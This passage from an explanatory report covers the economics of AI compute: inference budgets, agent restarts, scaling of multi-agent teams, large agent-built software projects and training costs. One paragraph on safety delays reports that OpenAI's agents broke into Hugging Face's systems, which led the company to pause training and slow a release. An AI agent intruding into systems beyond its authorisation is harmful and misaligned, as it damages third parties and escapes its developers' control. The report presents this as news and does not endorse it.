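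Better selection might recover some of this loss. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to easier maths problems and found it sound in more than 90% of cases, so a good checker could have used the reasoning to help identify correct answers. Newer models may be better checkers. In a small pilot reported in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a language model could often pick out the right submission on some benchmarks.

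### Longer reasoning

A model that builds on its earlier work can do better than one that starts over each time. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 on the MATH problems. They let the model revise its answers one after another, or search through partial solutions while a second model scored each step. Revision worked best on easy questions, and a mix of revision and fresh attempts often worked best on hard ones. Choosing the method by the question's difficulty matched the accuracy of picking the best of many independent attempts, with as little as a quarter of the compute.

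They also compared the small model with one about 14 times as large that answered each question once. To make the comparison fair, they gave the small model the training compute that it had saved. If the larger model has M times as many weights and both train on the same text, the small model can use

M + 3 × (M − 1) ÷ R

times its normal inference compute, where R is the number of tokens generated in use divided by the number used in training. The 3 comes from the ratio of training to inference compute per token. With M at 14, the small model gets about 258 times its normal inference at an R of 0.16, 63 times at 0.79, but only 16 times at 22.

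Snell and colleagues found that extra inference on the small model usually beat using a larger model on easy and medium questions, or when R was low. The larger model usually did better on the hardest questions, or when R was high. These results need some caution because the small model had special training in revising and checking answers, while the larger model got no extra attempts. The comparison also leaves out the compute used to judge each question's difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per question. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, still cites the finding that small models can beat larger ones this way, but warns that the gains depend on the task and on how the system searches for and checks answers.

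Epoch AI estimates from the charts OpenAI published with o1 in 2024 that using 100 times as much inference compute raised the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics contest, from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%.

The points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis. The inference line rises 30 points for each tenfold increase in compute. If a score of 20% costs $1 a question, 50% costs $10 and 80% costs $100, so the second 30-point gain costs ten times as much as the first. The line must flatten eventually, because no model can score above 100%.

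Repeated attempts can also produce nearly straight lines on such a chart, as in the table of 100 problems. Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* that OpenAI's chart therefore gives little evidence that o1 did better than brute force, although he guesses that it did. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later compared longer reasoning with repeated attempts directly in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*. They found that a 32-billion-weight model needed fewer tokens with longer reasoning than with majority voting, but that voting among parallel attempts could reach the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster.

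### When an agent should start again

An agent can work on one task for hours, using tools and revising its solution. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) works out when the agent would do better to start again. The study used open-ended tasks, such as packing shapes or speeding up code, where a program can score every version of the solution.

Repeated independent attempts provide a yardstick for how much extra thinking helps. Suppose a model makes n independent attempts and then another m, with no ties. Each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the best is in the first group with probability n ÷ (n + m), or odds of n to m. On the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Making ten times as many independent attempts is therefore worth 400 Elo points, whatever the task.

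Liu and colleagues ran four agents, including Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, for up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 tasks. At small budgets, several gained more than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, so continuing was better than starting again. By the largest budgets, all four were gaining less than 400 points per tenfold increase on the combined tasks. They were still improving, but new sessions would have improved the best solution faster.

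On a shape-packing task, the researchers split 100 million tokens into three sessions, the number their measurements suggested. The best solution from those sessions scored 264 Elo points above the result of one long session and 355 above the best of ten short ones. Those gaps mean it would beat the long session's solution about 82% of the time and the best short-session solution about 89%. Elo scores depend only on which solution is better, so the difference in quality could be small.

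People seem to slow down less than agents as they spend longer on a problem. In a programming contest that ran for days, the agents' progress flattened while the ten best human contestants kept improving and overtook them. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that people learn about a problem as they work on it in a way that agents don't. An agent's weights stay fixed during a session, and when its text grows too long, it has to summarize earlier parts. The comparison is based on elapsed time, not compute, and includes only the contest's best human players.

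### Scores at larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much today's models gain from larger budgets. They gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks. The last column below shows the average gain per tenfold increase in the budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
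|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software faults) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Extra tokens clearly help much more on some tasks than on others. The individual figures are less certain, because FrontierMath had only 12 problems, the gain there varied widely between models, and the TerminalBench budget rose by little more than a third. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) suggests that budgets matter most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and little where feedback is weak.

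McFadyen and colleagues tested feedback by letting models submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right and 9.3 when they weren't. On three of the other benchmarks, feedback made no significant difference. All these scores credit a model if any of its submissions was right, which overstates how well the models did without feedback. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

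AISI has tested still larger budgets on cybersecurity tasks. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports that each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and even then an average run cost only about $10. For a developer, the best budget is the one with the lowest cost per success. This cost is high at small budgets because few runs succeed, and it rises again at very large ones because runs that will never succeed keep using tokens.

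Newer models gain more from the same increase in token budget. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the tasks one recent model could complete 80% of the time from about 40 minutes of expert work to 4 hours. For the best current models, the length rose from about 2 hours to 14. The older model could therefore do longer tasks than the newer ones if it had twenty times as many tokens, but the newer models could do longer tasks when the budgets were equal. The past year's progress is about 60% faster when measured at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

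An earlier AISI study measured the effects of both more tokens and newer models on the same 32-step exercise. Using ten times as many tokens improved performance by up to 59%. With 10 million tokens each, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Eighteen months of model development therefore improved performance far more than a tenfold increase in tokens did. But it also took far more compute, as well as better algorithms and data, so the figures don't show which was the better use of a developer's compute.

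The evidence on where the gains stop is mixed. Ruiloba Portilla argues that performance levels off after a certain number of tokens, but AISI found no sign of this up to 100 million tokens in its earlier study. When McFadyen and colleagues re-examined the 32-step exercise, the oldest and newest of five models levelled off. The oldest seemed unable to get further, while the newest had already completed most of the steps. Only the oldest had reached a limit on its ability that would take better weights to overcome.

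When budgets are measured in dollars, larger ones also help on some tasks but not others. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares scores with spending per task on two security benchmarks. On Cybench, larger budgets raised scores because agents could explore for longer and recover from mistakes. On BOTS v1, which tests defensive work, they did not meaningfully improve scores, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score at a lower cost than some models that did worse. However, the paper applied the budgets to completed runs, and an agent told it had less to spend might have worked differently.

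### How long the extra cost lasts

Unlike training, longer reasoning costs money every time someone uses the model. In October 2025, Ord argued in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that most of the recent improvement had come from longer reasoning, and so carried this recurring cost.

He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, with an earlier Sonnet that he assumed was its starting point. He plotted the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it used, then read off how well it would have done with answers as short as the earlier model's. The improvement at that length is the benefit of training alone, and he attributed the rest to longer reasoning.

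| Benchmark | Gain at the same length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

These figures come from one pair of models. On MATH, the reasoning model used up to 30 times as many tokens, and Ord says that reinforcement learning taught it to use them productively. Without that training, the older model would probably have gained much less from a larger token budget. His calculation is better evidence about who pays for the improvement, and when, than about which use of compute caused it.

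Epoch AI agreed in February 2026 that new abilities often arrive with a large inference bill, but doubted that the bill would stay large. It estimated that the cost of a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, which is slower than the 13-fold in its figures for five benchmarks. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. If costs fall five- to tenfold a year, they would cancel a thirtyfold increase in about 18 to 25 months.

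Developers cut costs by training smaller models to match larger ones and by training models to reason more briefly. Better chips and serving software also make existing models cheaper to run. Epoch AI warns that costs may start to fall more slowly, because very small models may never make good general agents and models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle.

The two positions are partly about different things, since Epoch AI tracks the cost of a fixed level of capability and Ord is concerned with the cost of each new improvement. A task that costs $50,000 today might cost $5,000 in a year, but by then customers may want something harder. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reports that companies' total spending on AI was rising as token prices fell, and that higher inference costs than Anthropic had expected put pressure on its margin, which was about 40% in 2025. Tom's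 Hardware's estimate of about 85% for the first half of 2026 suggests that the pressure eased quickly, though the two sources may count costs differently.

Some of the growth in inference may reflect bigger tasks. In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt proposes measuring the cost of AI as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same work. If running a model costs $5 for a job a person would do for $50, and running its successor costs $50 for a $500 job, the cost has risen tenfold but the fraction is unchanged. Only gains that require a higher fraction bring AI closer to costing more than human labour.

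In AISI's data on software and cybersecurity tasks, the fewest tokens that any agent needed grew roughly as human working time to the power of 0.7 to 1. A task ten times as long would take five to ten times as many tokens, so its cost relative to a person's would stay level or fall. But AISI also says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and a one-hour task millions. That rise would be much steeper, unless "thousands" means tens of thousands. The data also cover only tasks that some agent solved.

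A high cost per use matters least when one success is enough, as with a proof, which only has to be paid for once. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a forum post, accepts that logarithmic returns probably limit how much the general public uses expensive reasoning, but asks whether a $100,000 query might solve a research problem that a $100 query couldn't. The nearest example so far is Astra's three further Erdős solutions, which took about $200,000 of extra attempts.

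## Whether many copies working together add up

A developer can also divide one large project among many copies. If a thousand copies did a thousand times the work of one, running more of them would be a good use of almost any amount of compute, but if they did only thirty times as much, training a better model would often be a better use.

Doubling the number of copies comes closest to doubling the output when the copies work on unrelated tasks, such as reviewing separate contracts. On a shared project, each copy depends on what the others do, and output usually grows more slowly than the number of copies.

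The parallel exponent, λ, describes how output grows with the number of copies. If one copy produces one unit of output, n copies produce n^λ. At λ = 1, doubling the copies doubles the output. At λ = 0.5, output grows with the square root of the number of copies, so a hundred times as many copies produce ten times the output.

| λ | Output from 100 times the copies | Copies needed to match a model twice as productive | Gain needed if training takes half the chips |
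|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times | 2 times as many | 100% |
| 0.75 | 32 times | 2.5 times as many | 68% |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 4 times as many | 41% |
| 0.25 | 3.2 times | 16 times as many | 19% |

The last column extends the earlier rule that training pays for itself if g > f ÷ (1 − f), which assumed that λ was 1. If training takes a fraction f of the chips and each copy of the new model produces a fraction g more, the condition becomes

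g > 1 ÷ (1 − f)^λ − 1.

When λ is low, the copies a developer gives up in order to train would have added little, so a smaller improvement in the model is enough to justify training.

A developer with many projects can avoid much of this loss by dividing its copies among them. At λ = 0.5, a thousand copies on one project produce about 32 times as much as a single copy. Split into a hundred teams of ten, each with its own project, they produce about 316 times as much as a single copy. A low λ therefore limits how fast a developer can finish one project more than how much the developer can do in total.

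### Where the output goes

Some steps have to wait for others. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up when a share s of the work must be done in order and n copies divide the rest perfectly:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n).

If 10% of the work is serial, ten copies finish 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred finish 9.2 times as fast, and a thousand finish 9.9 times as fast. The speed-up can't exceed tenfold, however many copies are run. Going from a hundred copies to two hundred would raise it only from 9.2 to 9.6, while a hundred copies of a model that did every step in half the time would raise it to 18.

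Under Amdahl's law, λ falls as the number of copies grows. If 10% of the work is serial, the λ for adding a few more copies is 0.9 when starting from one copy, 0.5 from nine, and 0.08 from a hundred. A λ measured on a small team can therefore be far too high for a large one.

Communication takes up more of the copies' time as the team grows. Sixteen copies form 120 pairs that might need to exchange information, and a thousand form 499,500. A coordinator reduces the number of channels to one per copy, but every message must then pass through the coordinator, which can read a limited amount. Copies also duplicate each other's work when nobody has divided it clearly.

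Copies of one model have a further problem, which is that they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that many copies estimate some quantity and that the errors of any two have a correlation of r. Averaging n estimates is then only as accurate as averaging

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. If r is 0.2, an assumed figure, ten copies are worth 3.6 independent estimators and a thousand are worth 5.0. Checking suffers in the same way. If two reviewers each miss a fifth of all bugs, both will miss 4% of them if their failures are independent, but 20% if they always miss the same ones.

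### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of copies with a single agent on the same total budget to find out what is lost by dividing the work. The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, using the same prompts and tools throughout. It tried four kinds of team. In the first, the copies worked separately and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In the second, the copies debated with each other. The third had a coordinator that assigned subtasks and checked the results, and the fourth combined a coordinator with direct discussion.

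| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software faults | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's rate. On the sixth set, command-line tasks, copies that worked separately did 2% better than a single agent, and teams with a coordinator did 19% worse. Across all the sets, teams did 0.3% worse on average, but the differences between tasks were very large.

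Records of the runs explain the two extremes. For a financial question, three agents could separately research news and regulation, company filings, and the effects on operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. Making an object in Minecraft took a single agent three short steps, each depending on the one before. The team split this work into looking up the recipe, checking the inventory and making the object, although every agent could already see the inventory.

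Kim and colleagues also found that the total number of turns, in which an agent reasons and responds, grew faster than the team:

turns ≈ 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

The formula, extrapolated to ten agents, gives 157 turns, compared with a measured 7.2 for one agent. The budget averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, so a single agent had about 670 tokens for each turn, and an agent in a team of ten would have about 30. The researchers conclude that on a fixed budget, each agent has too few tokens left for reasoning once a team has more than three or four members. But agents now often work with millions of tokens, and messages that use up a budget of 4,800 might hardly affect one that large.

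It is also unclear how equal the budgets were. The study reports that teams with a coordinator had about a third as many successes per thousand tokens as single agents, yet almost the same success rate. These results can't both be right if the teams and single agents used the same number of tokens.

Kim and colleagues say their most reliable finding is that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The statistical evidence for this is weaker than they suggest, because their strictest check confirms that teams do better on tasks where single agents do well, but not that adding agents helps less on those tasks. The 45% threshold did predict the outcome in 15 of 16 cases on the software and command-line tasks, each with only 20 problems.

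The study also gives some evidence on shared errors. Copies that worked separately failed 63% of the time, compared with 53% for single agents and 54% for teams with a coordinator. The separate copies had no vote or verifier, so this is weak evidence about repeated attempts. Mixing different models in one team, which ought to make errors less alike, hardly helped. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, while mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher.

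*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares single agents with teams on questions that require linking several facts in sequence. Given the same number of thinking tokens, single agents matched or beat teams across several model families. The paper explains this with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory implying that a message can't contain more information about a text than the text itself does. An agent working from another agent's summary may therefore lack information that a single agent would still have.

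The theorem covers what information is available, not whether a model uses it well. A single agent loses this advantage when the material is too long for it to read at once, or when it overlooks things in a long text. Teams ought to do best on tasks where this happens.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 divided a research question among copies of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which searched at the same time and reported back. On the company's internal tests, this system did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. When asked to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the system found them, while the single agent searched one company at a time and failed.

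However, the team had a larger token budget. Anthropic says that its single agents use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and its teams about fifteen times as many, so a team uses about 3.75 times as many as a single agent. If the test score counts as output, getting 1.9 times the output from 3.75 times the tokens gives an exponent of about 0.5. This estimate is rough because the token figures come from Anthropic's general data, not from that test. Anthropic attributes most of the benefit to the extra tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens used accounted for 80% of the differences in performance.

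Anthropic's engineers saw most of the losses that theory predicts. When they told agents to research the semiconductor shortage without more detailed instructions, one looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's research on 2025 supply chains. The lead agent had to wait for the slowest searcher before continuing. Anthropic also thought at the time that most programming offered fewer chances to work in parallel than research did.

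*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested agent teams of different sizes on building applications. Each agent used fewer tokens as teams grew to about eight members, then more as coordination took up more of the work. Total token use kept rising in larger teams, and tokens per agent don't measure the quality of the application, so eight isn't necessarily the best team size for a developer to choose.

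### Large software projects

Programmers have since used much larger teams of agents on single projects. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The copies had no coordinator. Each one claimed a task by writing a file to a shared folder, did the work, merged its changes with the others' and chose another task. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000.

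The work was easy to divide while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each copy could take a different test. Then the copies tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and all 16 hit the same bug. Each fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so λ was close to zero for that part of the project.

Carlini solved this with a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the new compiler, so different copies found different bugs. This better division of the work made the extra copies useful again without any change to the model's weights.

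The finished compiler could build Linux for three types of processor and passed 99% of most compiler test suites. The programs it compiled ran more slowly than those compiled by GCC, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Chris Lattner, who has designed several widely used compilers and programming languages, reviewed the code. Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Lattner thought it resembled a competent textbook implementation more than an experimental research compiler. Carlini tried hard to fix the remaining faults, but new features kept breaking old ones, and he concluded that the project had nearly reached the model's limits.

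*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a larger project. In May 2026, he converted the 535,496 lines of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which had bought it. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 and about 50 automated workflows, and no other engineer supervised the work. After 11 days, the Rust version passed all of Bun's tests. He puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

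At peak, 64 copies worked at once, in 16 groups of four. In each group one copy wrote, two looked for mistakes and one applied the corrections, so only a quarter of the copies were writing new code. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. This may have made their errors less like the writer's. The reviewers caught several serious memory faults, but 19 known regressions still got through. Most involved code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. A writer and a reviewer with the same weights might both miss that sort of mistake.

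Bun also shows how serial steps limit a fast team. The project's log records nearly 800,000 lines of code on the first day, none of which worked yet. The copies then had to make the code compile, run, and pass the tests, in that order. Sumner could divide the work within each stage, for example by giving different copies different parts of a list of about 16,000 compiler errors, but he couldn't change the order of the stages. Shared equipment also slowed the team. At first the copies interfered with each other's unsaved changes, and a single slow search could freeze the disk for minutes.

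The result appears to be in use already, since Willison (2026) found signs of the unreleased Rust version in his own installation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. But few large projects are as easy to divide as this one. The old program served as an exact specification for the new one, the work was split into 1,448 separate files, and the tests made more than a million checks. A new product has no such specification, so people have to decide what it should do while they build it.

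Neither Carlini nor Sumner had a single copy do the same job, so we can't calculate λ for either project. But both projects show that dozens of copies can work productively together if someone divides the work well.

### More code, few more releases

Even a team that writes code efficiently may not finish many more products. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the cumulative effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

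| Measure | Level after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. If commits measure work and releases measure output, the exponent is about 0.25. The comparison with λ is loose because the study measured the adoption of tools, not the number of copies. Some of the extra code may also have improved existing products without producing more releases.

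Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. (It equals the exponent above only by coincidence.) The argument that experiments are the limit relies on a production formula. In that formula, with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.25, unlimited AI output would raise the final result by only 26%. Demirer and colleagues' model has several stages with different weights, so its ceiling may differ.

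They also looked for an effect on users in four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations and exclude software that companies write for their own use.

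For an AI developer, this evidence counts against running more copies only while people remain the bottleneck. Sumner had copies do most of the reviewing, and Bun's tests did much of the rest, so one person could supervise what 64 copies produced. Without a good test, someone must still read the work or accept the risk of not reading it. A better model could help there by producing code that needs less review, while more copies of the same model would add to the code waiting for review.

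### Whether better models make better teams

λ may depend on the model as well as on the task and how people organise the work. A better model could divide a project more sensibly, write clearer instructions and notice sooner that another copy has already solved a problem. Training would then both increase each copy's output and make the copies' work add up better.

The second effect would matter most to a developer with many copies. If a new model raised λ from 0.5 to 0.6, a team of 16 copies would produce about 1.3 times as much, and a team of a thousand twice as much, even if no single copy had improved. A developer that expected to run large teams would therefore have an extra reason to train first.

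Agents have become better at working together. In June 2025 Anthropic wrote that agents were not yet good at coordinating with each other in real time, and that early versions of its system had sometimes started 50 helpers for a simple question. Eight months later, Carlini's copies were choosing their own tasks and resolving frequent conflicts between their changes. When he had tried the same project with earlier models, the first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project.

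This progress doesn't show that λ rose. Each copy of Opus 4.6 was also a better programmer, which would have improved the compiler even if the copies coordinated no better than before. People had learned how to organise agents too. For example, Carlini used GCC, and Sumner set rules against interfering with other copies' changes.

The most direct test found slight evidence for the opposite. Kim and colleagues tested two Google models on the same web research tasks in teams of up to nine agents. The weaker model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven agents. The stronger one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did best with fewer when the agents debated, and gained little from having more than five when they had a coordinator. Kim and colleagues also combined strong and weak models from the same company, for each of three companies. In all three cases, teams with strong workers and a weak coordinator beat teams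 with weak workers and a strong coordinator, so the workers' ability seemed to matter more than the coordinator's.

Both models in the first test date from 2025, and the tasks were short enough that a strong model may have needed less help. No single agent could finish a project the size of Bun in a reasonable time, and a better model might well make use of a larger team there. Testing this would require giving an old model and a new one the same long project, with teams of several sizes, and comparing how quickly each model's output levelled off as the team grew.

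## What a better model costs in time and compute

Developing a better model takes time and uses far more compute than the final training run, which produces the released weights. The longer it takes and the more compute it uses, the more the new model must improve on the old one for training to be a better use of compute than running more copies.

### From experiments to release

Development starts with experiments, and a single question can take many of them. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training text from different sources, trained 1,024 models of 100 million weights each, which took about 1,800 chip-hours. One run of its largest model, with 4 billion weights, took 1,700. The researchers estimate that the whole project used 51,000 chip-hours, including about 17,000 for preliminary work, failed jobs and other unreported runs.

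Each small model took less than two hours on one chip, so a developer with enough chips could have trained all 1,024 in an afternoon. Experiments take longer when researchers need the results of one round to design the next. Preparing data can overlap with these experiments. Pre-training requires collecting and filtering text, and reinforcement learning also requires building tasks with reliable checks. Developers publish little about how long either stage takes.

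The later stages are better documented. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a timetable for a version with 32 billion weights. Training and evaluating it took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, including about 47 days of pre-training and nine of post-training. At $2 per chip-hour, the cluster would have cost $2.75 million. The team ran the post-training stages several times with different settings, and lost at least one of the five days of final reinforcement learning to technical faults.

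Larger models have taken about three months to train. Epoch AI lists 95 days for GPT-4, 100 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for the largest Llama 3.1 and 90 for Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. There are no comparable figures for the leading models of 2026, but OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

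That run probably left most of OpenAI's chips free for other work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the company had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If Astra's chips were GB200s, each worth about 2.4 H100s by Epoch AI's figures, 100,000 of them would have been about a seventh of that total, which has grown since.

Training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but Epoch AI expects this to stop at around nine months. A developer that wants the best possible model by a certain date can train for longer only by starting earlier, with older chips and methods. If L is the length of the run and g is the combined growth rate of hardware and algorithms, the result is proportional to

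L × e^(−gL),

which is largest when L = 1 ÷ g. Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, so g is ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4 a year. The best length is then 8.6 months. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, as in the newer estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the best length would fall to 4.6 months. Faster progress therefore favours shorter runs on more chips.

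Post-training and testing add weeks or months. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* relays a March 2026 report that OpenAI had finished pre-training a model called Spud. OpenAI released it as GPT-5.5 about a month later, on 23 April. Pre-training may have ended earlier than the report suggested, because some Nvidia employees had already tested the model for several weeks (Axios, *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, 2026). GPT-5.5 came only six weeks after GPT-5.4 (Goldman, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, Fortune, 2026). A developer can release models that often, even if each takes much longer, because it can develop several at once.

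Safety work can add further delays. In summer 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company also slowed work on Astra until it had suitable safeguards. Astra came out on 3 September. OpenAI delayed a larger reinforcement learning run for later versions until 28 August. The company says its safety standards have to rise as its models become more capable, so safety work may take longer for each new model. Running more copies of a model that has already passed its tests would usually avoid most of this delay.

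### How much of the cost is the final run

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of final training runs with three companies' total spending on R&D compute. The spending that doesn't go to final runs goes to experiments, synthetic data, and models that the companies never release.

| Company | Final runs' share of R&D compute spending | Other R&D compute per $1 of final runs |
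|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | $7.10 |

The two Chinese companies disclosed their R&D compute spending when they sold shares to the public. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending with the models it released about a quarter later. They estimated the number of operations used to train each model and converted it into money:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

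Peak speed is measured in operations per second, and utilisation is the share of that speed the run achieves. Most of the uncertainty comes from utilisation, which they put at roughly 15–35% for pre-training, and from the price, which they put at roughly $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Across these ranges, a run of 10²⁴ operations on the chips they assume would cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from such ranges. Each time, they used the same utilisation and price for every model, because errors in these figures would probably affect all the models alike.

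The final ranges are wide. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. This figure is somewhat too low because Denain and Wu couldn't also remove the research spending on those models.

The shares also measure spending, not operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending.

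If the final run uses only 9.6% of the compute that goes into development, a project with a 30-trillion-token run uses as much compute as about 590,000 copies writing for a year, compared with 57,000 for the run alone. But this figure is an average, and a developer's next model may need much less compute. If the developer has already done the research, it needs compute only for the run and any remaining tests. Much of the research will also help with later models, so its compute shouldn't all be counted toward a single model.

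### Why a follower may pay less

A company behind the frontier can avoid some experiments because others have already done them. It can read their papers, hear rumours about their methods, study their models' behaviour, or train on text those models produce. Even knowing that something is possible saves money, because the company can stop looking into alternatives.

If followers save mainly on experiments, final training runs should make up a larger share of their spending than they do of a leader's. MiniMax fits this prediction. Denain and Wu note that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for training. Z.ai doesn't fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's.

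Data from three companies can't settle the question. MiniMax's lead over the other two largely disappears without its video models, and the OpenAI figure comes from an earlier year. Z.ai's R&D figure covers only computing services bought from others, not hardware it owns. The share is also a poor measure of what a follower saves. If copying a leader halved the cost of both experiments and final runs, the follower would spend half as much but its share would stay the same.

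### Shorter routes to better weights

To get a better model, a developer can give an existing one more post-training, which changes the weights without repeating the months of pre-training.

OpenAI relied heavily on post-training for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although earlier whole-number versions of GPT had each used about a hundred times as much as the last. Before reasoning models, developers typically spent about a hundred times as much on pre-training as on post-training. In Epoch AI's example of $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training, tripling pre-training would cost another $400 million and tripling post-training another $4 million. With the new reinforcement learning methods, tripling post-training helped at least as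 much as tripling pre-training.

Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In the example, the cost of the run falls from $202 million to $22 million. The estimate rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

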